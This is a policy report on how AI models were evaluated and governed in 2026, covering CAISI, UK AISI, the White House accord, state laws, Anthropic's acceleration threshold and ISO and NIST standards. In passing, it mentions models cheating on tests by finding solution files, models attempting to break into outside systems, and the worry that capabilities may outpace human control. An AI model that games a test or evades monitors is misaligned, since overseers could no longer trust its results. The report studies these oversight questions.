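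Published figures for its budget differ. The Associated Press reports $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer puts the budget at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan, and the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
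|---|---|---|
| Legal powers over developers | None | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary cooperation |
| Annual funding | $10–15 million | About $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Findings listed in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | None | Several vulnerabilities in each |
| Public reports on models | Halted in June 2026 | Continuing |

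A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, risks and tests, so the developer decides what goes into it. CAISI may have reported problems privately, so its absence from these cards doesn't prove it found none. Transformer itself says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But a finding that stays private can't influence other developers or help establish a common method.

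The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may not have resulted from a CAISI referral, even though CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed them, and seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president. It cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was not among them. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff were the ones who later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

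Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence, but outsiders can't easily check this. Without the results, they can't tell whether the politicians overrode reassuring tests, or whether the tests showed that the models were dangerous and the politicians may have reached the same conclusion for other reasons. They also can't tell whether the administration applied the same standard when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

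CAISI had also lost its main way of influencing people outside government. On 10 June the Wall Street Journal (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*) reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. The order gave security officials, including the National Security Agency, a larger part in testing. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. A month earlier, the White House had made it take down an announcement of planned work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

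There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as the details of how testers got a model to break into a network. Stopping every public assessment, including comparisons of how well models perform, is harder to justify. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing. By then OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI inspects, had called for the center to have more money and responsibility. OpenAI may well have preferred civilian testers it knew to security officials who might slow its releases.

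The centre's leadership was also unsettled. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, leaving the head of NIST to fill in. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

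Critics told the agency that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official had told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason for the move. The Mythos episode gives the argument for moving closer some weight, because CAISI's findings seemed either not to reach the people who decided or not to sway them. But if CAISI reports privately to those people and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell when somebody softens a finding.

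Congress could give CAISI a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing auditors. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to sideline or abolish. But developers and ministers could still ignore its findings unless the law also required someone to respond to them.

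### What UK AISI's influence rests on

UK AISI can't compel developers either. Its greater influence comes partly from money, which pays for more staff and more thorough tests. Transformer reports that the institute routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute tests leading systems before and after release, and that companies use the results to strengthen their safeguards. A developer that gives the institute access therefore gets expert help with problems it would probably want to fix anyway.

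The institute is also well connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute's findings feed into the work of regulators that do have powers.

In late November 2026, the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website on 30 November, and Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's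 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham called for an international agreement and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it took both the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get him worried about AI.

UK AISI is arguably as close to the prime minister as critics fear CAISI will become to the president. An important difference is that UK AISI still publishes its test results. Anyone can compare them with ministers' statements about them, which makes it riskier for a minister to misrepresent a finding. But the institute published the letter because Burnham asked it to, and a future prime minister might not make such a request.

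Influence also has limits when a company disagrees. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company safety assessments differ. A developer has good reason to cooperate when the institute finds a flaw that engineers can repair in a week, but much less if the institute concludes that the company should delay its most profitable model by six months.

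### Britain's plans for statutory powers

British governments have long considered giving the institute a legal basis. The Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an early promise to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult "shortly" on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. But when asked in a parliamentary question in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament. In May 2026 an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough. The minister who replied again pointed to rules on how people use AI, along with new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

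The government's position had begun to shift by September. It refused to back Sobel's bill but said it was "exploring" targeted action, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. A month later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

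The Commons committee made a much more definite proposal on 18 November, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. In practice, the institute would probably choose test settings such as the number of attempts and the token budget, since it would produce the evidence.

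Groups outside Parliament have disagreed about UK AISI's role. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Safety first?*, argued in 2024 that new statutory powers should replace the voluntary approach. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, preferred to keep UK AISI out of regulation so that it could remain a trusted technical body. Engineers may speak more freely to testers who can't fine them, but separating testing from regulation would preserve only some of that openness, because the engineers would know that the testers' evidence goes to a regulator who can fine them.

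At the start of December 2026, the institute still had no statutory powers. The government plans to seek international agreement on safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 before introducing dedicated legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for that order is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a British law would have limited reach over them. The committee had asked ministers not to delay safeguards in Britain while they pursued an agreement.

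10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that UK AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards cover testing and other governments adopt them, UK AISI will have helped to write the measurement rules before it has any legal right to inspect, so a developer could still turn its testers away.

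## What happens when AI companies write the standards they are judged by?

Suppose a law or a public pledge requires an AI company to test its models adequately, but no public body has defined "adequate". The company must then define it in its own safety framework, and an auditor has no other standard to audit against. If the framework allows one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks and sets the threshold for further action at 40 solved tasks, the auditor will confirm that the company made one attempt per task, correctly counted 38 solved, and had no duty to do more. The company passes an accurate audit, but nobody outside it has considered whether one attempt was enough.

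Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies in this position are setting standards, whether or not anyone meant them to. When a dispute reaches court, judges will probably consult the company's paperwork because they have little else to go on.

American employment law shows what a public measurement rule adds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but it doesn't specify how to measure a disparity. Federal agencies specified that in 1978, in guidelines they wrote for pencil-and-paper tests. Under their best-known rule of thumb, a test is suspect when one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass, the ratio is 75%, and the employer will probably have to justify the test even if it described the gap as acceptable in its own documents.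 Nobody has written an equivalent for AI hiring tools, so the companies that run them are working out for themselves what the law requires, according to Just Security.

The lack of an outside standard can cause serious harm. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced a correction as the harm grew.

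Just Security proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to check a company against something other than the company's own choices. Many developers in Europe have no such rule for now because technical standards are late. The main American commitment of 2026 also fails the test.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It commits each company to four layers of checks:

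1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
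4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. An article in the National Law Review adds that it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, which test methods to use and whether anyone will publish the results. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts this "self-policing" with an order the president signed in June, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release.

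The companies will also fill in the missing standards. Under the accord, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, they will meet to "establish standards and best practices". The accord adds that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. If Congress does that, it will probably start from whatever the companies have written by then.

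The accord gives the companies even more power by requiring the auditor to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", because each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of its models' attempts to break into outside systems, and the monitor catches half, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended.

The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The table shows those dates, as listed in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), and the task force's own deadline.

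| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company has minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance |
| About 1 February 2027 | The task force's recommendations to the president, 120 days after its creation |
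| No date | Completion of the first audits |

The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. This may be harmless, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. But a company that agrees on the scope of an audit before writing the standard can tailor each to the other. If it asks the auditor to help write the standard, the auditor will later judge its own work.

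Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls". This wording suggests that each company will set its own minimum, so there could be six different ones. The task force may still recommend something stricter. Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. His stated priority, though, is how companies report incidents, which is a different problem from how they measure a model beforehand.

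### California, New York and Illinois

State law can penalize a company for breaking its own promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and takes account of national and international standards, but the developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but no state body has a standing right to test a model.

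New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act leaves the tests to the developers. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The office can make some rules, but it isn't obvious that this power extends to test protocols.

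Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further on inspection by adding audits by outside firms. An auditor with inside access to the company could catch a developer ignoring its own framework, which an official reading summaries might miss. But if the auditor checks only for compliance with that framework, the audit can't show that the framework itself is too lax.

Laws of this kind can also discourage ambitious promises. A developer that promises ten attempts per task and makes five has broken the law, even though it tested more than a rival that complied by promising one attempt and making it.

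Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of doing something similar. Anthropic has a voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin objects that the second is weaker and contains nothing binding on models that the company uses only internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53. A company might innocently keep two documents because it wants to set itself goals that it couldn't safely guarantee in court. But when a law enforces whatever a company writes down, the company can choose which of its promises the state will enforce.

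Developers also want to influence the federal rules that may follow the state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and Calvin says the bill would override significant parts of state law.

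### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it can be to apply a company-written threshold, even with an unusually well-informed inspector. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic calls this threshold "dramatic acceleration" and sets it at a factor of two, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. No public protocol specifies how to measure that factor.

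Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew partly on a survey of its staff. In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the report's section on automated research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the level of risk. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), a new report in August described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, but not yet doubling its speed.

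By then Anthropic had invited METR to investigate. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied internal data on computing power and training, the scores of unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with key staff. They published their assessment on 5 November. The public version relies mainly on an index that Anthropic had adapted from one by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. If the score rises at a steady rate, its slope over time shows how fast the models are improving. Since October 2025 the slope had been about 1.9 times its earlier value, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

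Other figures for the same company differ widely:

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 12× | How much more productive staff using the best internal model felt | Informal polls on Slack |
| 1.9× | Growth of Anthropic's index compared with the period before October 2025 | METR's estimate, including unreleased models |
| 1.7× | Acceleration reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's estimate, without the newest internal models |
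| 1.55× | How much AI had in effect sped up the staff's labour | A low-confidence guess by Redwood Research about an earlier model |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little effort, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The estimate of 1.9 falls just short of a threshold of two, but the interval extends well above two, so a company that counted uncertainty against itself would have to say that it might have crossed the threshold. The answer also depends on the baseline. The August report compared Anthropic's research with that of an imagined company without AI help, whereas METR compared it with Anthropic's own research from March 2024 to October 2025, when staff already had some help from AI.

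The answer could also depend on how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7, which would put Anthropic below the threshold. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 3, and the same calculation would then give 2.6.

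People who had read the policy closely disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis, so an outsider can't tell from the announcement whether Anthropic accepted METR's measurement.

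METR separately concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz noted in his commentary on the *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trustees had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so. This correction therefore came from an arrangement that the company was free to refuse.

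### Who controls the evidence

Anthropic could redact anything from METR's assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to describe its access, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that the conclusions have a stronger basis than the published evidence, but they have to trust METR's account of it.

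Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The safety argument is serious, but it is harder to credit because it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. A publicly accountable inspector could have read the full report in confidence and confirmed which passages were dangerous to publish.

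Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions such as customer data and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But METR was the only evaluator in this tier, the highest of three. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

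METR is fairly independent financially. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, and it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page. But AI companies give it free use of their models, and it can't do this kind of work at companies that refuse it access.

### Google DeepMind measures something else

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one new model scored above the trend, the company attributed the result to more computing power and organisational investment.

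These figures can't establish whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic but not at DeepMind, because each company built its own index and the two are different. The share of code changes that need a human is also a poor measure of speed. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom worked alone, so a company could double its pace while people still took part in nearly every change.

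Anthropic's figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, isn't directly comparable, because a person may also contribute to a task Claude leads and a development task isn't the same unit as a code change. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Kavukcuoglu may have meant something that the October measures didn't capture, or the situation may have changed in six weeks. An evaluator with METR's access to both companies could calculate the same measure for both, but no rule requires either company to allow it.

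### The case for company-written standards

Companies know far more about their models than officials do. METR considered the two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with it to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring this kind of acceleration, and an official who tried to design the measure without them would probably have done worse. But METR acquired much of that knowledge in 11 weeks and used it to dispute Anthropic's public report, which weakens the case for letting the company decide. A standard-setter needs access to what the companies know, which it can get through inspection powers or by hiring people who have worked there.

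Companies can also update their standards quickly. The National Law Review article argues that a general requirement for effective controls and independent testing may age much better than detailed technical instructions. This is persuasive for tools and tasks, which evaluators replace all the time, but weaker for thresholds, because a company can loosen a standard as quickly as it can tighten one. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. A regulator would normally have to announce a plan to drop such a rule and hear objections first.

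The best argument for letting companies set standards first is probably that it leaves room to experiment. Nobody knows the best way to measure AI-accelerated research, and a government that fixed a method in 2024 might have chosen staff surveys. Company frameworks have also produced ideas that spread. METR set out the basic components of responsible scaling policies in September 2023, its 2025 list of published frameworks covered eight companies, and it has since catalogued the elements they share. But outsiders learn little from an experiment if each company uses its own index and withholds the data. Companies could keep trying their own methods while also reporting one common measure, which would take some effort but restrict them very little.

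Better measurement also has to lead to action. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, formerly led responsible AI strategy at Meta. Bogen says outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper Bogen co-wrote warns that companies may capture the system or use it to keep out competitors. It adds that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may leave out harms to civil rights, so a discriminatory model could pass every test if companies choose what to measure.

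### Auditors ask for rules

Some firms that might do the accord's audits want stricter rules for themselves. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of vastly different rigour. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent checks on the auditors' own work. She writes that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. An auditor could easily end up in that position if a company hires it in December and finishes its standards in January.

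A second auditor made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Suppose one firm insists on running each task ten times, which takes three weeks, while another runs each task once and finishes in three days. Both can sign a report that satisfies the accord, but the second firm is cheaper and less likely to find anything embarrassing. Without a minimum standard, the careful firm has to lower its own standards or lose the contract.

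These firms would profit from the rules they propose. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and an accreditation requirement would send work to firms that already have it. This doesn't make the argument wrong, since a firm that wanted only easy money might prefer no rules at all, but it does affect which rules the firms are likely to favour. Qualifications modelled on accounting and cybersecurity audits would suit established assurance firms better than a nonprofit like METR, whose staff know how to measure a model but may never have audited a company's controls. Desai acknowledges that audits need both kinds of expertise. If the FRONTIER Act's licensing scheme became law, officials would have to decide how much of each to require.

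## Can technical standards bodies write the rules in time?

In most industries, firms that wanted common rules for audits would turn to a standards body. The main one for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). If SC 42 agreed on a way to test for dangerous capabilities, an inspector could hold every developer to the same method. SC 42 has published dozens of AI standards since its work began in 2017, but its testing documents don't yet include such a method.

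### How a consensus standard is made

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Those that join a committee as participating members must vote on its main drafts, while others may only observe. In August 2024, SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers, according to the policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The table follows the stages as ISO describes them. The default ballot lengths come from *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Standards Norway training handout.

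| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Default time for voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members decide whether to start | A simple majority, with at least five members offering experts | 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | A working group writes drafts | Agreement among the experts | No ballot |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | Consensus on the technical content | 8 weeks |
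| Enquiry | All ISO members comment and vote | Two thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks, after 8 weeks for translation |
| Approval | All members vote yes or no on the final text, if the committee holds this vote | The same as for enquiry | Skipped by default, or 8 weeks if held |
| Publication | ISO publishes the standard | Nothing further | No ballot |

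Voting and translation alone take 48 weeks if a text goes through every ballot in the table, including the optional one at the approval stage. Most of the remaining time goes to drafting and debating the text. The whole process takes up to 36 months by default. The shortest path takes about nine months, for a text good enough to go straight to the enquiry vote.

The voting rules also let a minority block a text. If all 39 participating members vote, 26 must be in favour, so 14 countries can stop it. Countries outside the committee count towards the second test. If 60 countries vote in total, 16 can send the text back to the committee by voting against it.

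Working group members are supposed to act as independent experts rather than national delegates, but somebody has to pay for their time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) points out that standards bodies charge significant membership fees and that people with the right technical skills usually already work in industry. A large AI company can spare two engineers for three years of meetings, while a civil rights group may struggle to send anyone. Outsiders don't usually see current drafts, although ISO asks its members to circulate the text widely at the enquiry stage.

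### Three years is a long time for a test

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, after finding faulty grading and leaked answers. If an ISO committee had begun to standardise the benchmark immediately, the default track would have produced a standard in August 2027, a year and a half too late. The shortest track would have finished in about May 2025, giving inspectors nine months to use the standard before OpenAI dropped the benchmark. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, although the committee can start sooner.

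Some measurement rules last much longer than any set of tasks. A rule that evaluators must report the number of attempts, the token budget and the margin of error would have been as useful in 2024 as it is now. A threshold such as "40 of these 100 flags" goes out of date with the tasks. A threshold that describes a harm may last for years, but it leaves inspectors arguing about how to measure it. Slow standard-setting is therefore a serious problem for tasks and numerical thresholds, but a fairly minor one for reporting rules.

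### What exists now

Much of the existing work is about managing organisations that make or use AI. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers a company's policies and processes, so a company can be certified without anyone measuring how well its model can hack.

SC 42's testing work is in a separate series, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, an overview published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. An organisation identifies its system's risks and then picks suitable tests, such as checks on data quality or on the model itself. Two organisations that see the risks differently could legitimately choose different tests.

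Part 8 is more relevant to measuring how many flags a model can capture. It will cover generative AI systems that answer text with text, including their safety, and explain how to analyse and interpret results. Singapore proposed it to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a newly registered project with a working group's draft. Because it focuses on text, it may not help much with testing agents that spend 15 hours breaking into a network.

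The series also includes Part 7, on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which ISO registered as a project in April 2025. If Part 7 takes the default three years, it will come out around April 2028. Part 3, on verification and validation, reached ISO's final-draft stage in 2026.

NIST publishes faster because it doesn't need a two-thirds vote. Its draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, came out in January 2026 and was open for comment until the end of March. In August it released a draft of its TEVV-Athlon framework, a four-stage method organisations can use to build their own assessments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November with a request for comments on another draft. "SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from it compared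 with, for example, searching the internet. Good methods for measuring uplift would help with biological risks in particular, because the worry is often about what a model enables a novice to do.

NIST comes closest to fixing a protocol, through its testing programme. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that developers haven't seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Entrants must meet the programme's technical requirements and evaluation criteria, so developers can't each choose a favourable method. But participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases accepts only a limited number of models. NIST also cautioned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

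The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also moves much faster than ISO. Its members set it up in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages. Members still disagreed about how flexible a report template should be. The network published its first full guidance in July, about seven months after the San Diego meeting.

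The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science managed this partly by leaving out the harder subjects, such as red teaming, uplift studies and most issues specific to agents. On the rest, it gives sound practical advice. It advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgements, keep full logs and look for models that cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. It also advises them to run several trials of each item, but lets them choose how many. One evaluator could report 38 flags and another 66 for the same model, and both would have followed the guidance if they documented how they counted.

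| Document or programme | Status | Does it fix a test protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2, overview of AI testing | Published November 2025 | No, it helps organisations choose tests |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3, verification and validation | Final draft, 2026 | No, it gives guidance on processes |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red teaming | Project registered April 2025 | Not yet |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, generative text systems | Early project in June 2026 | Not yet, but it may standardise parts of one |
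| NIST AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026 | No, it offers practices for designing one |
| NIST AI 800-3, statistics for benchmarks | Published February 2026 | No, it covers only how to calculate uncertainty |
| NIST AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon | Draft, August 2026 | No, organisations design their own |
| NIST's guidance on uplift | Draft, November 2026 | Not while NIST is taking comments |
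| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Launched July 2026 | Yes, for models whose developers enter them |
| The international network's guidance | Published July 2026 | No, it explains how to design one |

None of the finished documents sets a capability threshold. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members gained some experience in 2025, when they jointly tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, as described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

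### Europe's late standards

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems for hiring, education, policing and border control, to make these systems accurate, robust and open to human oversight. It leaves most of the detail to technical standards, which did not exist yet when the EU passed the law.

In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that spring that the standards should be ready by early 2025. The bodies missed an August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security, and the Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing to postpone parts of the Act. Under the proposal, most of the high-risk duties could start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026, or as late as August 2028 for AI built into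 products that other safety laws already cover.

Some of the delay was predictable from the request. The Ada Lovelace Institute noticed that the request was full of terms that are partly technical and partly moral or legal. To write a standard for robustness, for example, a committee has to decide how thoroughly to test a system and which situations matter most. Just Security adds that the Act's requirements can conflict. One article requires effective human oversight and another requires accuracy, but the most accurate system may be impossible to oversee. Legislators left this choice to committees that often had too little money and too few people who understood both the law and the engineering.

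Tying a legal duty to a standard also gives companies that don't want the duty a reason to delay the standard. Companies have seats on the committees, where they can argue over every clause. Nobody has shown that firms deliberately held up the European standards. The Commission's proposal limits the incentive by setting final dates, and the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate.

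Canada tried leaving the details to government regulations instead. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have left officials to define "high-impact" systems and harm later. Critics from industry, unions and universities complained that they couldn't judge a law whose main rules had not been written. The bill lapsed in 2025.

Even if the European standards had been finished on time, an inspector could not have used them to decide whether to count 38 flags or 66, because they cover particular uses of AI. The dangerous abilities of general-purpose models fall under separate duties and a code of practice.

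### Who decides, and who pays to read the result

Just Security says that companies on standards committees have reasons to keep specifications loose. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful firms may instead push for complex standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. A large developer could reasonably want both a vague threshold for dangerous abilities and expensive paperwork for everyone. The policy brief on safety institutes adds that most national bodies in SC 42 lack deep expertise in AI and depend on information from domestic companies and others in their countries.

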